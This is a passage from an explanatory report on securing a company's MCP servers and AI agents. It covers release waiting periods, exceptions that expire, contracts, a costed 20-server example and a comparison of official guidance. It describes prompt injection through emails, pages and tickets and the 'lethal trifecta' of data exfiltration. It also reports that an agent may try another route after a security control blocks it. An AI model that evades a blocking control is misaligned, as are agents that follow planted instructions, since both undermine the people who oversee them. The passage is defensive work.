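If an attack lasts roughly two and a half hours, as the LiteLLM attack did, a three-day wait works until about 96 per cent of users adopt it. If discovery takes two days, a seven-day wait works until about 71 per cent do.

However, in this model the same number of people install the malicious release before anyone discovers it, so waiting changes who the victims are but not how many there are. This supports Paterson's moral objection. Waiting reduces the total harm only if scanners or reviewers find the release before that many people have installed it. A company that waits can help by scanning new releases in the meantime and reporting what it finds.

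Paterson would prefer package registries to hold every new release for a few days before distributing it, as the Debian operating system does before packages enter its testing version. A company can do this on a small scale by holding new versions in its own catalogue while it scans them. Paterson considers installing a package outside a project's settings an easy way to bypass a wait by accident. If every machine had to install from the catalogue, the wait would cover those installs too.

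### Exceptions that expire and tools nobody uses

A team may have a good reason to leave out a measure for a month, but nothing prompts it to reconsider when the month is over. A written exception should name the missing measure, the reason, the owner and an end date, after which the tool stops working unless someone renews the exception.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends expiry dates for permissions that one agent passes to another. Security exceptions could expire too, though this is largely untested. People may renew them out of habit, or an exception may expire while its owner is on holiday and stop an important job. A warning a week in advance would help, as would requiring someone other than the owner to approve a second renewal. Assuming ten minutes per exception, the paperwork would take little time. Exceptions should also be narrow,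 covering one version of a package instead of all its future releases.

Abandoned trials need an end date too. The company could ask the owner about any tool that has gone 60 days without a call, then revoke the tool's key and delete its server if nobody objects within two weeks. Revoking the key matters more, because anyone who has copied it could still use it after the server is gone. A 60-day rule could also flag a tool for a job that runs once a year, so the owner needs a way to mark that tool as still needed.

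### Contracts and support for maintainers

The company has to check a supplier's updates, but the supplier may have little reason to make that easier. A contract can give it one by requiring it to fix serious vulnerabilities within a set time, provide a list of the software's components and give notice before changing a tool's definition. Any unannounced change would then deserve immediate attention.

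Large buyers can negotiate such terms more easily than small ones, and a free server has no seller to negotiate with. Companies that use one may spend less by paying its maintainer than by each doing the same work. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 companies each spend six hours a year reviewing the same server's dependencies, 300 hours in total. If each paid the maintainer $120, the $6,000 would buy 60 hours at $100 an hour, perhaps enough to publish a reviewed lock file that all 50 could use. But each company would still prefer the others to pay. Paying a lone maintainer also doesn't add a second reviewer, so lending an employee for a few hours a month might help more.

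Registries already receive some funding. Paterson notes that Anthropic gave $1.5 million to the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, partly for supply-chain security. There is no comparable evidence on whether small payments to MCP server maintainers improve security.

### A company with 20 servers

Suppose a company has 20 MCP servers, four of which can change production systems. All the hours in this example are assumptions.

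| Tier | Servers | Owner | Routine updates | Security fixes | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can change production systems | 4 | A named engineer for each, with a deputy | Every two weeks | Next working day | 8 |
| Can reach internal data | 10 | A named regular user of each | Monthly | Within a week | 6 |
| Public data only, with no company keys in reach | 6 | One platform engineer for all six | Every three months | Within two weeks | 1 |
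| Work shared by all tiers | – | Security lead | – | – | 5 |
| Total | 20 | | | | 20 |

Each production server gets two 45-minute reviews a month and half an hour for checking permissions and changed definitions. Each internal-data server gets 36 minutes a month, and each public-data server gets half an hour every three months. The shared work takes one hour for repeating the inventory search, one for exceptions and unused tools, one for urgent fixes and two for reviewing a new server. The organisation installs routine updates only once a release is seven days old.

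The first week takes 20 hours:

- Find the servers, name the owners and revoke the keys of abandoned tools (7 hours).
- Send each network server a request without a token, and take any that answers with private data or tools off the network until it has a login (1 hour).
- Restrict the keys of the four production servers (4 hours).
- Install those four from reviewed lock files (4 hours).
- Pin their tool definitions with an existing wrapper (2 hours).
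- Require a person to approve any action that changes production (2 hours).

In the rest of the first month, the company can restrict the keys, install the lock files and pin the definitions of the ten internal-data servers, which takes about 25 hours. Sandboxes and the catalogue can wait until the second or third month. The six public-data servers can also wait if they run on a machine that holds no company keys. A gateway may never be worthwhile for a company this size.

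The 20 hours of monthly work cost $24,000 a year at $100 an hour. Reviewing every server as closely as the production ones would take 45 hours a month. If the practices halve the risk of an attack, they pay for themselves when the company's expected loss without them is above $48,000 a year, which is equivalent to a 4 per cent annual chance of losing $1.2 million. A company with less to lose could maintain only the four production servers and the inventory, which would take nine hours a month and cost $10,800 a year.

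### Where official guidance agrees

Several public bodies published advice on agents in 2026. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May, and the NSA published its MCP guidance the same month. On 27 October, the US standards agency NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST's draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to limit them is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

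They all favour giving tools and agents as little access as possible. NIST, the joint guidance and Microsoft also recommend involving people in high-impact decisions. Microsoft, which makes VS Code and Copilot, links its invoice example to tool misuse and supply-chain vulnerabilities, two of the risks in OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The table compares their more specific advice.

| Source | Advice for everyday work | Costly or untested part |
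|---|---|---|
| NIST, as reported by Biometric Update | Give each agent its own identity and temporary, revocable access | Current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Allow only approved tools and versions, and say who owns the risk | Several agents have to approve moderately risky actions |
| NSA | Keep an inventory and scan for unknown servers | Signatures on individual messages; security proxies that are still maturing |
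| Microsoft | Review changed tool descriptions and turn off "Allow all" | Much of the monitoring depends on buying and connecting several Microsoft products |

The inventory, approved versions and narrow access are good places to start because a company can introduce them without anyone else's cooperation. Signed messages need support at both ends of the connection, so a company can't add them to a server that somebody else runs. Having several agents approve an action multiplies the model's running costs, and the same malicious text might mislead all of them.

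The joint guidance also says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under that rule, the company in the example shouldn't connect its four production servers to an agent. Following the rule would remove the largest risk, but the company would lose what may be its most useful tools. The same guidance describes how to approve high-stakes actions, so it is evidently also meant for organisations that go further.

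### What remains exposed

Even if the company does all of this, an attacker can still hide instructions in an email, a web page or a support ticket that the agent has to read. The NSA and the joint guidance recommend filtering such content, but a filter can miss an instruction that looks like an ordinary request.

Errico and colleagues describe what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, receives content from untrusted sources and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents an attacker from using the agent to steal data this way. For example, one agent could summarise support tickets without access to the customer database, and a separate agent could search the database without ever reading tickets.

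This separation has to cover all the servers an agent uses together, since three low-risk servers can form the dangerous combination. It also doesn't prevent every kind of harm, because an agent that can restart a production system could follow a malicious instruction to do so without sending any data out. Errico and colleagues add that an agent can cause harm with no attacker involved, for instance by trying another route after a security control blocks its first attempt.

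Some jobs need all three abilities. An agent that answers support tickets has to read what customers write, look up their accounts and send replies. The company can have the server limit each session to the account of the customer who wrote the ticket. A malicious customer could still make the agent misbehave, but it could reveal only that customer's account.
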